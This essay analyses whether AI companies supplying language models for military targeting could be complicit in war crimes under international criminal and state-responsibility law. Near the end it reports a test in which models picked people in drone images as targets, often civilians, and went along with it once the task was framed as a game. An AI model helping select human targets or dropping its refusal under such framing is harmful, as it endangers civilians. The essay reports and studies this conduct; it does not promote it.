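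The evidence against Tesch came mostly from his own staff, according to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official law report. A bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had found a travel report by Tesch in the files. According to Sehm, it described a meeting at which army leaders proposed killing Jews with prussic acid, and Tesch's offer to train SS men in the method. Sehm made a note of this, then burned the note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered reading in a travel report that the gas could kill people. Another said Tesch had told her the gas was being used to kill people, and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied everything, and his lawyer argued that such a careful man would never have left a state secret where any clerk could read it.

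The prosecution also relied on the quantity of gas supplied. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month. Weinbacher's lawyer had a good answer. Killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so the amount needed to murder half a million or even a million people would not have stood out among the legitimate orders. AI providers could make a similar argument about usage figures. A unit that asks a model about 1,000 lawful targets and 20 unlawful ones generates almost the same bill as a unit that asks about 1,020 lawful ones.

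Nobody produced direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. The prosecutor argued that he ran the firm while Tesch was away, for as many as 200 days a year, and couldn't have done so without reading the travel reports. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, pointed out that Weinbacher earned a commission on profits and asked whether he would have watched the figures. Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS would have managed without Tesch. The court convicted both men, and both were hanged.

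Drosihn may have known more about the camps than Weinbacher did. He had inspected delousing chambers in several of them, and said he had told Tesch about things he saw there that were contrary to human dignity. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), an educational project about the Neuengamme camp, says he had also taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial. But the judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz, he was not guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him without giving reasons, so we cannot tell whether it doubted his knowledge or only his influence. The clerks who had read the travel reports never faced charges.

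In 1948, an American tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted three IG Farben directors of a charge over the supply of Zyklon B gas to the SS. IG Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that controlled the Zyklon B business, and the three directors sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied large amounts of the gas to the SS, which had used it for mass murder. But the evidence did not show that the three had any real influence on Degesch's management or significant knowledge of what its customers did with the gas. The judges thought that large deliveries to concentration camps proved little by themselves, because crowded and filthy camps needed insecticide.

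Both courts required knowledge, and the different outcomes seem to come from the evidence. Tesch and Weinbacher ran the business from day to day, and witnesses described what its files contained. The IG Farben directors supervised from a distance. An AI company's chief executive who negotiates a military contract in person is closer to Weinbacher's position, and an outside board member is closer to the directors'. But the inference that Weinbacher knew depended on records he could read. If the prompts are on a military network, a chief executive may find nothing about a strike in the company's files.

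Drosihn's acquittal is a reason not to establish complicity by combining one person's knowledge with another person's power. But it shouldn't reassure every engineer. Drosihn was charged in Hamburg with supplying gas, and he was not proven to have any influence over the supply. An engineer who tunes a model for a unit, knowing that the unit uses it to find families to kill, makes their own contribution to the killing.

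### Would accepting a risk be enough?

Some lawyers think a knowledge requirement lets developers off too easily. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose holding people liable as accessories if they knowingly contribute to an AI system that carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm. This would cover programmers and procurement officers as well as operators and commanders. The required mental state would be *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing a result as possible and going ahead regardless. They would treat the AI itself as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold its human accessories responsible for what it does.

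Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Intelligence staff began using it widely once its error rate fell to 10 per cent, and analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation. Scharf and Bazzy argue that blaming only the analysts would leave out those who built the system and approved the procedure. They also worry that developers benefit under fault-based rules from not learning too much about their own systems. They reject strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, partly because it would need a new treaty. They think the existing rules on accessories could be adapted without one, and they cite Katanga as evidence that the ICC is willing to be flexible.

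Katanga is a weak foundation for a standard of awareness of a substantial risk. As Scharf and Bazzy say, the judges convicted Katanga without proof that he directly intended the crimes, but they required that he knew the group intended to commit each one, which is a higher standard. The proposal also conflicts with the default rule in Article 30. The International Criminal Court's *Jugement rendu en application de l’article 74 du Statut* (2014), the Katanga judgment, says that this rule requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different requirement. Scharf and Bazzy cite scholarship that finds room for *dolus eventualis* in Article 30, but the ICC's judges have generally demanded near certainty. At one point, Scharf and Bazzy's article extends liability to people who "should have known", which is negligence and even further from what the Statute requires.

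A second difficulty is that a model shares no criminal purpose with anyone. Article 25(3)(d) refers to a "group of persons", and software has no intention that a developer could know about. Scharf and Bazzy reply that their approach doesn't require giving AI legal personality. But then it is hard to see what calling the software a co-perpetrator adds. If an officer committed a war crime with the model's help, the developer may be the officer's accomplice without that label. If the officer reasonably relied on a false answer, no human committed a crime, and the label doesn't supply the missing guilty mind.

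The proposal makes more sense as a change to the law than as an interpretation of it. Scharf and Bazzy are right that a knowledge standard gives companies a reason to avoid finding out how their products are used. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this, because it covers only those who already believe their products are being used in crimes. A legislature could make reckless supply a separate offence, with a lower penalty than complicity in a war crime. The offence would have to exclude justified risks, since every maker of artillery shells knows that some will hit the wrong target.

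### Twenty errors in a thousand

A provider can foresee errors without knowing of crimes. Suppose 2 per cent of the targets a model suggests are misidentified civilians, or 20 in every 1,000 on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains none is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 600 million. A provider that knows the error rate can therefore be practically certain that some suggestions in each such batch are wrong.

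What happens to the 20 depends on the people who review them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| How the unit reviews the suggestions | Errors caught | Civilian targets struck | Legal character of those strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts make every feasible check | 18 | 2 | Honest mistakes |
| Analysts check every target, but carelessly | 10 | 10 | Breaches of the duty of precaution, not war crimes |
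| Analysts know the error rate and approve everything unread | 0 | 20 | War crimes if recklessness is enough; probably not under the Rome Statute |

A provider that knows only the error rate can't tell which of these units it is supplying. If it is supplying the careful unit, it can foresee that strikes will probably kill civilians by mistake, but there is no crime for it to know about. Anthropic's admissions about its own product therefore prove little by themselves. In its complaint against the Pentagon, which *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reproduces, the company claimed a "unique understanding of Claude's risks and limitations", including Claude's capacity to make mistakes. Because most of what an army buys makes errors, this claim only rules out a defence that nobody at Anthropic had thought about them.

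If the provider learns that the unit skips verification, the case for knowledge becomes strong under the tribunals' test. The provider then knows that the officers are aware of the error rate, that they could check and don't, and that about 20 in every 1,000 strikes will hit civilians as a result. It doesn't need to know which strikes will be unlawful, just as a man who gives a rifle to a sniper he knows shoots at civilians can be convicted without knowing who the victims will be.

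At the ICC, the same provider would have a better defence. A prosecutor could argue that the officers know civilians will die in the ordinary course of events, and so intend those deaths. The officers could answer that the crime lies in directing an attack at civilians, and that for each target they were 98 per cent sure they were aiming at the enemy. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the officers' argument seems stronger under Article 30 as judges have read it. It weakens as the rate rises, and an officer who approves targets knowing that half are civilians can hardly claim to be aiming at fighters.

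It is less clear how good the provider's information has to be. The brief that the Tech Justice Law Project and others filed in June 2026 gave Anthropic notice of the allegation that operators approve targets within seconds, but receiving an allegation without measurements does not amount to knowing that it is true. An executive who found the allegation convincing and then avoided a chance to check it would be close to wilful blindness.

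Anything the provider learns is relevant only to help it gives afterwards, such as delivering the next version or sending engineers to improve the current one.

### Knowledge divided among employees

In a large company, the facts that add up to knowledge may never all reach one person. For example, a researcher might measure the 2 per cent error rate, while an engineer posted to a military headquarters sees analysts approving targets without reading them. A sales executive who has heard neither fact might then renew the contract.

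None of the three is an obvious accomplice. The researcher doesn't know about the analysts, the executive knows nothing relevant, and the engineer has no say over the contract. International criminal law judges individuals on what they knew, so a prosecutor can't combine the knowledge of all three to establish a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy mention a related problem within development teams, whose members often understand only part of the system.

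American courts sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have resisted this approach, especially where the offence requires a guilty intention, because combining what innocent employees knew can make a company guilty when no employee is. That objection is persuasive for a charge as grave as complicity in a war crime, but less so if managers deliberately kept employees from sharing what they knew, since someone then had a guilty reason for doing so.

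Military secrecy makes it harder to judge what a provider knows. An engineer with a security clearance may be legally barred from telling an uncleared executive what happens at military headquarters. The executive is then truly unaware, and nobody at the company chose to keep them so, but the company did choose to sell on those terms.

A provider that is more involved in military operations would know more about them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to one of the company's red lines if the department called them in real time. Michael treated this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. If the two sides had agreed to such calls, Anthropic would have learned about particular operations before they happened, and could no longer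 have claimed to know only in general how the military used Claude.

### What Anthropic knew, and when

Anthropic knew that it was supplying a military at war. In early March 2026, days after the bombing of Iran began, it said its top priority was to make sure American forces kept their tools "in the middle of major combat operations", and it offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost. The statement shows that Anthropic knew about combat, most of which is lawful. It came before reporters revealed that a preliminary American assessment had blamed US forces for Minab.

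Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in that strike, but the legal question is what Anthropic's leaders knew when they supplied the model, before 28 February. Learning in June that Claude had processed the file on the school would not have made the earlier supply criminal. Knowledge gained after a crime can support a charge of complicity only for help given later, or where the helper had promised beforehand to help afterwards. Amodei's ignorance in June also does not prove that nobody at the company had been told about unverified targets in January, though no public evidence suggests that anyone had.

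From June onwards, Amodei knew that the military had probably killed more than a hundred children, that it used his company's model to help find targets, and that he could not rule out a connection between the two. He was therefore aware of a risk, which would matter to Scharf and Bazzy, but that still does not amount to knowing that officers were committing crimes.

The evidence most awkward for Anthropic may be an instruction to its models. The Tech Justice Law Project quotes a declaration filed in the lawsuit, according to which the models are "instructed to assume" that the Pentagon's operators are "acting under lawful authority". The groups say that this instruction and the removal of safeguards would enable and escalate crimes.

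The instruction has an ordinary purpose. A model that demanded proof of authority before translating an intercepted message would be useless to an intelligence agency, and the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control showed how a model built for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. The instruction also concerns who the operators are, not whether each of their orders is lawful. An officer with a valid commission can still order an attack on a school. A model could accept the officer's authority and still point out that the building has a playground. It is unclear from the quoted words whether Claude Gov would do so.

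The instruction is a very weak defence. A company can't come to honestly believe that its customer obeys the law by telling its software to assume so, just as a bank wouldn't become innocent of money laundering by having its computers mark every deposit as clean. The instruction is also weaker evidence for the prosecution than the groups suggest, because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts and would have learned nothing from a more suspicious model unless the military passed on the model's objections. It would be much more damaging if Anthropic had written it, or kept it in a new version, after learning that operators were using Claude to select unlawful targets.

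## State responsibility for assisting another state

Companies supplied the language models in Maven, but other governments also helped the United States fight Iran, mainly by letting it use bases on their territory. International law has a rule for when a government shares responsibility for a wrong that it helps another government commit. The rule doesn't bind companies, but it is useful for judging an AI provider because governments and providers both give help that an army can use for lawful and unlawful operations.

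### Article 16

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the responsibility of states. Under Article 16, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, regards Article 16 as customary law, which binds every state.

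Aid can take almost any form. The Commission's commentary lists financing an activity, providing an essential facility and helping to abduct someone abroad as examples. The aid need not have been essential to the wrongful act, but it must have contributed significantly to it. Like the criminal tribunals, the Commission sets no numerical threshold for a significant contribution.

The assisting state has to know the facts that make the act wrongful, but it doesn't have to believe that the act is wrongful. The commentary makes this point about similar wording in Article 18, on coercion, where ignorance of the facts is relevant to responsibility but ignorance of the law is no excuse. A government that knows its ally is bombing a working school can't escape responsibility by believing that the law allows it.

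The condition that the act would also be wrongful for the helper means that states aren't held to treaties they never signed. If France and Spain agree not to import a pesticide, and Spain then buys some from Brazil, Brazil isn't responsible for Spain's breach because it wasn't party to the agreement. The condition makes little difference in war, since the ban on aggression and the basic rules on attacks bind every state.

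A helper is responsible for its own help, not for the whole wrong. If the wrong would clearly have happened anyway, the helper doesn't have to pay compensation for it. A supplier's argument that a rival would have stepped in can therefore limit the compensation it owes, but doesn't excuse its help.

### Knowledge or intent

Article 16 itself mentions only the assisting state's knowledge. The commentary adds that the state must have given the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and that the officials responsible must have intended this. An earlier draft covered only aid "rendered for the commission of" a wrongful act. The Commission removed that wording from the article but kept much the same idea in the commentary.

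Suppose a government refuels an ally's bombers. It knows that one squadron regularly bombs crowded markets and would much prefer that those attacks stop, but it keeps refuelling the squadron because it wants the ally to win. The government is responsible for assisting the market attacks under the text of Article 16, but under the commentary it can argue that it never intended to assist them. Governments nearly always arm their allies for strategic reasons, so a strict reading of the commentary would exclude most military aid from Article 16.

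The Commission was cautious because states give many kinds of aid through many agencies, and it didn't want them to bear the risk that the recipient would divert the aid to something unlawful. This is a good reason to excuse a donor whose ambulances end up carrying mortars, but a poor one to excuse the government in the refuelling example, because the squadron does with the fuel exactly what the supplier expects. A sensible compromise would be to treat a state as intending whatever it is practically certain its aid will bring about, which would make the refuelling government responsible but excuse the ambulance donor.

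No court has settled the matter. Moynihan (2016) lists earlier disputes over states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or helped with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. Nolte and Aust examined similar cases and found the rules too undeveloped to give a clear answer in every case.

Governments often avoid the question of complicity by denying that the act they assisted was wrongful. In 1986 Britain let American aircraft take off from its bases to bomb Libya, and Libya called Britain partly responsible. Margaret Thatcher's government replied that the raid was lawful self-defence against Libyan terrorism. If the raid was lawful, Britain was not complicit, whatever it knew or intended.

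### Serbia and Srebrenica

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica. Yugoslavia had for years given that army the aid for which Perišić later stood trial. Bosnia had sued Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention in 1993, and Serbia later replaced Yugoslavia as the respondent.

The International Court of Justice (2007) held, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia had not been complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica. The judges had little doubt that the killers had used resources from Belgrade. But they interpreted complicity in the light of Article 16 and held that a helper must at least know that the killers intend to destroy the group. Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade knew. The Bosnian Serb leaders decided on the killings shortly before they began, most of the killings took place within four days, and it was unclear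 whether anyone had told Belgrade in time.

The Court left open whether an accomplice must also share the killers' intent. Two of the four judges in the minority thought not. *Declaration of Judge Keith* relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule that knowing of the intent is enough. *Declaration of Judge Bennouna* argues that requiring shared intent would turn the accomplice into a co-principal.

The International Court of Justice also found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty under the Convention to prevent genocide. This duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. According to the court's summary of the case, the Yugoslav authorities "could hardly have been unaware" of that risk once the army decided to take Srebrenica. They had close political, military and financial links with the killers and did nothing to restrain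 them.

The judges said that how much a state must do to prevent genocide depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, within the limits of the law. They thought Serbia could be responsible whether or not its pressure would have worked, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. But Serbia owed no compensation for failing to prevent the genocide, because nobody could show that its pressure would have saved the victims.

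This distinction would matter for a state that supplies AI for targeting. Its ally may choose and attack a target within hours, so the state will rarely know about an unlawful strike in advance, and its complicity in that strike would be hard to prove. A duty to prevent would be harder to avoid if the state had received warnings about its ally's methods for months. But the Court based Serbia's duty on the Genocide Convention and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent other serious violations. For war crimes, the nearest equivalent is in the Geneva Conventions.

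### The duty to ensure respect

Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICJ reads this as requiring each state to try to make other states comply, even in wars it isn't fighting in. The United States rejects that wider reading, which makes it harder to use against American suppliers.

The Court applied the duty to arms exports in Nicaragua's case against Germany. In March 2024 Nicaragua asked for an emergency order to stop German military aid to Israel during the war in Gaza, arguing that Germany could not have been unaware of how Israel would use the weapons. The judges refused the request by fifteen votes to one, according to the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024).

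The order gives little reasoning but recites Germany's account of its export controls at length. For each licence, officials assess whether there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. By Germany's figures, the value of new licences fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and 98 per cent of the licences since the war began were for equipment other than "war weapons". The dissenting judge, Awn Al-Khasawneh, pointed out that Germany had also licensed 3,000 anti-tank weapons, although the enemy they were to be used against had no tanks.

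Germany's victory was limited, because the Court refused to drop the case and reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to countries at war, "to avoid the risk that such arms might be used" to violate the Conventions. Judge Sarah Cleveland added that a supplier must actively find out whether such a risk exists. In Judge Dire Tladi's view, Germany has a continuing duty of due diligence, so a check made before the first delivery isn't enough. These are individual opinions attached to a provisional order, which didn't decide whether Germany broke the law. They suggest that a state can be at fault for failing to ask about the risk, even if it knows too little to be complicit under Article 16.

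### Does a model count as arms?

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 turns part of this into a rule for export officials. Article 6(3) forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the export if that risk is overriding. Germany and Britain have joined the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

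The treaty covers eight kinds of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, together with their ammunition and parts. A language model that summarises intercepted messages is none of these. Software built into a missile's guidance system might count as one of its parts, but Claude in Maven helps people choose targets and isn't part of the missile. On an ordinary reading, Article 6(3) doesn't apply to Claude.

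Other lists are wider. The European Union's list of military goods includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence. That description would fit Maven well but would hardly fit an ordinary chatbot. Claude Gov is harder to place because Anthropic adapted a general model for national security customers. A government can also control models without classifying them as arms. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, though it announced in May that it would rescind the controls.

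Article 16 doesn't depend on any of these lists, since any significant aid can count. The lists still matter because they determine when an official must decide whether to grant a licence. If an official licenses a model for a foreign army knowing that the army uses such models to find and kill civilians, the state has arguably given aid of its own. If no licence is necessary, the company can sell the model without the state doing anything, and the state's inaction is much harder to describe as assistance. A critic would then have to rely on the duty to ensure respect.

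### Helping with the war on Iran

The attack on Iran has prompted unusually open debate about Article 16, because most international lawyers consider the war illegal and several American allies had to decide whether to help. Spain refused to let the United States use its bases in ways inconsistent with the UN Charter. Britain also refused at first, after its attorney general reportedly advised that helping could make Britain complicit in a wrongful act, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*.

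On 1 March, after Iran had fired at countries across the Gulf, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave the United States permission to use British bases for what the UK government (2026) called a "specific and limited defensive purpose". American aircraft could destroy Iranian missile sites that threatened countries not previously involved in the war. On this view, the strikes were lawful defence of other states, so Britain was not complicit in a wrongful act. On 20 March ministers confirmed that the permission also covered sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, Reuters (2026) reported.

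Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that this distinction can hold in practice. The same Iranian launcher may fire at Kuwait one day and at an American base the next. American pilots may find it hard to accept that they can attack missiles aimed at the Gulf states but not those aimed at their own forces. Tjorben Studt's *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) goes further, arguing that no American strike can count as defensive, because each is part of one war of aggression.

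Studt's conclusion seems too sweeping. The Gulf states had a right to defend themselves against attacks on their cities, and they kept that right even though the United States had started the war. But Britain would need to know which missile sites the Americans were hitting and why. When a member of parliament asked how the government helped ensure that strikes from British bases complied with the laws of war, the minister declined to discuss another country's operations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026). The minister added that Britain considered requests for its bases case by case and weighed the legality of all its support to allies, and pointed to the legal summary published on 1 March.

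*Gulf States and Iran* (Opinio Juris, 2026) considers what would follow if Gulf states let American forces move troops, weapons and fuel through their bases without launching attacks from them. It argues that the conditions of Article 16 are easily met, because assisting aggression is plainly wrongful and the Gulf governments could hardly deny knowing the circumstances. This reading follows the text of Article 16. The commentary on Article 16 would give those governments a better defence, since several of them had tried to talk Washington out of the war. If American forces had launched attacks from Gulf bases, the host states might themselves have committed aggression under a 1974 UN definition, but Just Security reports that those states deny allowing such attacks.

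Two other cases are closer to supplying software. The American base at Ramstein in Germany has reportedly served as a logistics hub for the war, and may also relay the data that controls drones. Russia has allegedly given Iran satellite images to help it find American targets. Studt argues that providing the images would be lawful if Iran used them to hit military targets in self-defence, but unlawful if Russia knew Iran was using them for unlawful retaliation. The table compares the likely results under the text of Article 16 and under a strict reading of its commentary, assuming the reports are true and the help was significant.

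| Helper | Help | If knowledge is enough | If the helper must also intend the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Bases for moving troops, weapons and fuel | Probably complicit in the attack on Iran | Doubtful for those that opposed the war |
| Britain | Bases for strikes on missile sites | Complicit if those strikes were unlawful | Much the same, because Britain wanted the strikes to happen |
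| Germany | Logistics and perhaps drone data through Ramstein | Probably complicit | Doubtful if it only continued an old arrangement |
| Russia | Satellite images for Iran | Complicit in strikes it knew were unlawful | Complicit only if it meant to help with those |

Whether the war was legal is a separate question from whether the Americans fought it lawfully. Even if a strike on a missile site was lawful self-defence, the crew could still break the laws of war by failing to check the target. In March Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the British attorney general only about this danger. A campaigner quoted by Middle East Eye said the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war includes preventing violations when the risk is foreseeable. Britain first gave permission the day after the strike on the school in Minab, when little was known about that strike. By 20 March the press had reported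 the preliminary American finding of fault, so ministers had a strong reason to ask how the Americans were checking their targets.

### From states to companies

None of these rules makes Anthropic or OpenAI responsible for anything. The International Law Commission (2001) says its articles "deal only with the responsibility of States". The rules can still affect a provider in three ways: a state may be held responsible for what the company does, the company's home state may have to restrict its exports, or the company may adopt the rules as a standard for its own conduct.

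Under Article 5, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives the company governmental powers and the company is using them. The commentary's examples include a security firm that guards prisoners and a railway company with police powers, though the railway's ticket sales would not count. Selling a language model is closer to selling tickets. If a contractor's employee had legal authority to approve air strikes, Article 5 would probably apply to those approvals.

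Article 8 covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and courts have interpreted control narrowly. The United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and helped them select targets. The ICJ still held in 1986 that the contras' violations were not American acts, because the United States had not been shown to control the particular operations. A contract to supply software falls well short of such control. But if the US government instructed a company to adapt a model for a foreign army's unlawful operation, the company's work would count as American aid, and Article 16 could then apply to the United States.

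Even where Article 5 or 8 applies, it makes the state responsible, not the company. Neither article adds much for the American strikes on Iran, because American forces carried them out and the United States is already responsible for what its forces do.

Export restrictions affect a provider more directly, but only when its model goes abroad. Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon were domestic. An export ban could affect the Israeli military, which has used commercial models from American companies, or a European provider selling to the United States.

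Article 16 is useful as a standard that a company adopts for itself because responsibility depends on what the supplier knew about the facts. A provider couldn't excuse itself by citing a government lawyer's opinion that an obviously unlawful practice was lawful. Suppliers would also be responsible only for their own contribution to an attack, not for the attack itself. The Srebrenica judgment adds a good reply to the claim that one company's refusal would be futile, since OpenAI, Google and xAI might achieve together what none of them could achieve alone. The judgment also ties responsibility to influence, and Anthropic had more influence over the Pentagon while Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks than it would have had as one supplier among eight.

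A state is responsible for assisting another state only if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. A corporate standard should drop this condition, so that the act need only be unlawful for the customer. The UN Charter forbids states to start wars, and a company can't break that rule itself, so keeping the condition would excuse every provider that knowingly helped with an illegal war. The condition is meant to protect states from being held to treaties they didn't sign, and companies don't need that protection because they don't sign treaties.

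The commentary's requirement of intent also suits AI providers poorly. The Commission feared that governments would be held responsible for aid that the recipient diverted, but an army that chooses targets with a targeting tool is using it for its intended purpose. Without the requirement, a company that supplies a large army still wouldn't be complicit unless it knew of a particular wrong or an established practice and contributed significantly to it, as under the Furundžija test.

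A company also has less information than a government. Britain can require the target list before it gives permission, and can refuse the next flight if it objects to the targets. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or withdraw a model after delivering it. It would be unfair to blame a provider for not using powers it lacks, and the ICJ judged Serbia only on the influence it had. But Serbia hadn't agreed to the limits on its influence in a contract, whereas a provider can decide before delivering a model whether to accept terms that leave it unable to see or stop what its customer does.

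## The thresholds applied to four kinds of supply

Armies get language models in four main ways. They can download a model that its maker has released publicly, buy ordinary commercial access from a cloud company, run a government version on a classified network, or have the provider's engineers adapt a model to military work. The kind of help the provider gives, and what it knows about how the model is used, differ in each case, so one supplier can be complicit in an unlawful strike when another would not be.

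To compare them, take again the unit that finds enemy officers' families with a language model and kills them in their homes, and suppose it has done this for months. An accusation alone wouldn't give the provider credible notice of this pattern. In June 2026, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* warned that AI systems in military targeting risk facilitating violations of international law. A provider that read it would have learned of a danger, but not which unit was committing crimes or whether its own model was involved. Suppose instead that UN investigators publish the unit's records, which describe the practice and show analysts using the model, and the strikes continue. An executive who reads the records knows that further help will probably assist further crimes, which is enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal's test.

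### Open weights

A model has open weights if its maker publishes the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computers, where the maker can't see what they ask it or take the copy back. The maker can forbid military use in the licence, but can do little to enforce the ban.

The best-known military example is ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by adapting an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorised this use. The researchers had described an experiment, and no public evidence shows that ChatBIT helped to choose a target. Days later Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors. One contractor,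 Scale AI, released a version called Defense Llama for planning military operations. According to Fortune (2024), much of the US military's work with generative AI at that time still seemed to consist of small projects and tests.

Without notice, a company in Meta's position is not legally complicit. It published the same files for everybody and knew nothing about the unit that downloaded them, much like Twitter in the *Taamneh* case. It also deserves little moral blame, unless it had good reason to expect crimes and ignored it.

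Notice of the killings changes less here than in the other cases, because the company has already given its help. But the next release would be a new act. If the company publishes a much better version knowing that the killers will download it within days, it knowingly helps them along with everyone else. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that the new version had a substantial effect, since the unit already has the old one and can also download competitors' models. The company also has a moral reason to go ahead that an arms dealer lacks, because its other users have lawful purposes and it can't publish the model for them alone.

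A company that makes open models may also supply them directly to a military. Reflection, the start-up that DW lists among the seven companies with classified-network agreements, has the Pentagon as a direct customer. If Reflection installs and supports the military's copy, it is in nearly the same position as a provider with a government version, even if anyone else can download the same model.

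### Commercial access through a cloud company

The Israeli military bought its OpenAI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Associated Press established this in February 2025 from internal company data, documents and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

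An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. He could then search the text for, say, people giving each other directions, and the military's own AI systems could use the result to pinpoint a location. Another officer reported seeing targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes a case from the investigation in which software mistook a word meaning "payment" for one meaning "payload". People went on a target list as a result, although someone caught the error.

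The figure of nearly 200 measures growth in use, not the number of targets. If a military had been sending the models ten documents a day, it would now be sending almost 2,000, and most of them might have nothing to do with a strike. The data also didn't show which OpenAI models the military used.

*AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025) also does not trace a death to one of those models. It describes a strike on a car that a source confirmed was a mistake. An intelligence officer said AI had helped to pinpoint every target in the past three years, and had probably pinpointed a house that the car later left. But he thought the error could have happened at any point, and he was talking about AI in general, including Israel's own systems. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped to select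 the target.

OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its policies barred customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. About a year earlier, it had changed its terms, which had banned military use, to allow some national security work. The Israeli military would not answer detailed questions about commercial products. It said that its analysts and senior officers independently examined the targets AI suggested, and that the tools produced more targets faster without losing accuracy. Microsoft declined to comment. Nearly three months later, it acknowledged supplying the Israeli military in an unsigned blog post, but said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reports.

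OpenAI's reply is relevant to what it knew, but doesn't show that its models made no contribution. A translation that leads analysts to a house helps them just as much whether the army bought access to the model from OpenAI or from Microsoft. The cloud company can see the customer's account and bills and can close the account, while the model's maker may have to ask the cloud company to act.

Neither company is legally complicit without notice. Microsoft could tell from the surge that an army at war was relying on its services, but not that the army was using them to commit crimes, just as large orders for Zyklon B proved little by themselves. The surge was still a good reason to ask questions, so a company that ignored a similar surge would deserve some moral blame if it could easily have gotten answers.

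Once a cloud supplier has notice of how its model is being used, it is more exposed to a charge of complicity than a publisher of open weights, because it continues to provide the service. If it knows that the unit in the example uses a particular account to find families, and it leaves that account open, it knowingly assists the next strike. It would struggle to claim that it could not act, since Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. Whether the help was substantial would depend on what the unit used the model for. Translating the message that contained the address would probably count as substantial help, but tidying the minutes of a meeting would not.

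A provider can't rely on its model to refuse such work. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked AI models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians, and those that refused did the task once the researchers made it look like a game. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was given an image of people lying on the ground, its reasoning included the line "Must not overthink safety." The test covered images, not intercepted messages, but the results make it hard for a company to say it assumed its ordinary model would never help choose a human target.

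### A government version on a classified network

When Anthropic announced its Pentagon agreement, it called Claude Gov "custom built" and said that Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks". Anthropic therefore knows who its customer is and broadly what the customer does, but most of that military work is lawful. Without notice of unlawful use, the provider is not complicit under any of the criminal tests.

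The provider of a government version bears more moral responsibility than a cloud company does, because it has only a few customers for that version and knows that some of them kill people, while a cloud company can't investigate all of its millions of customers. Contract terms that keep the provider from seeing how these customers use the model are a poor excuse, because the provider agreed to those terms.

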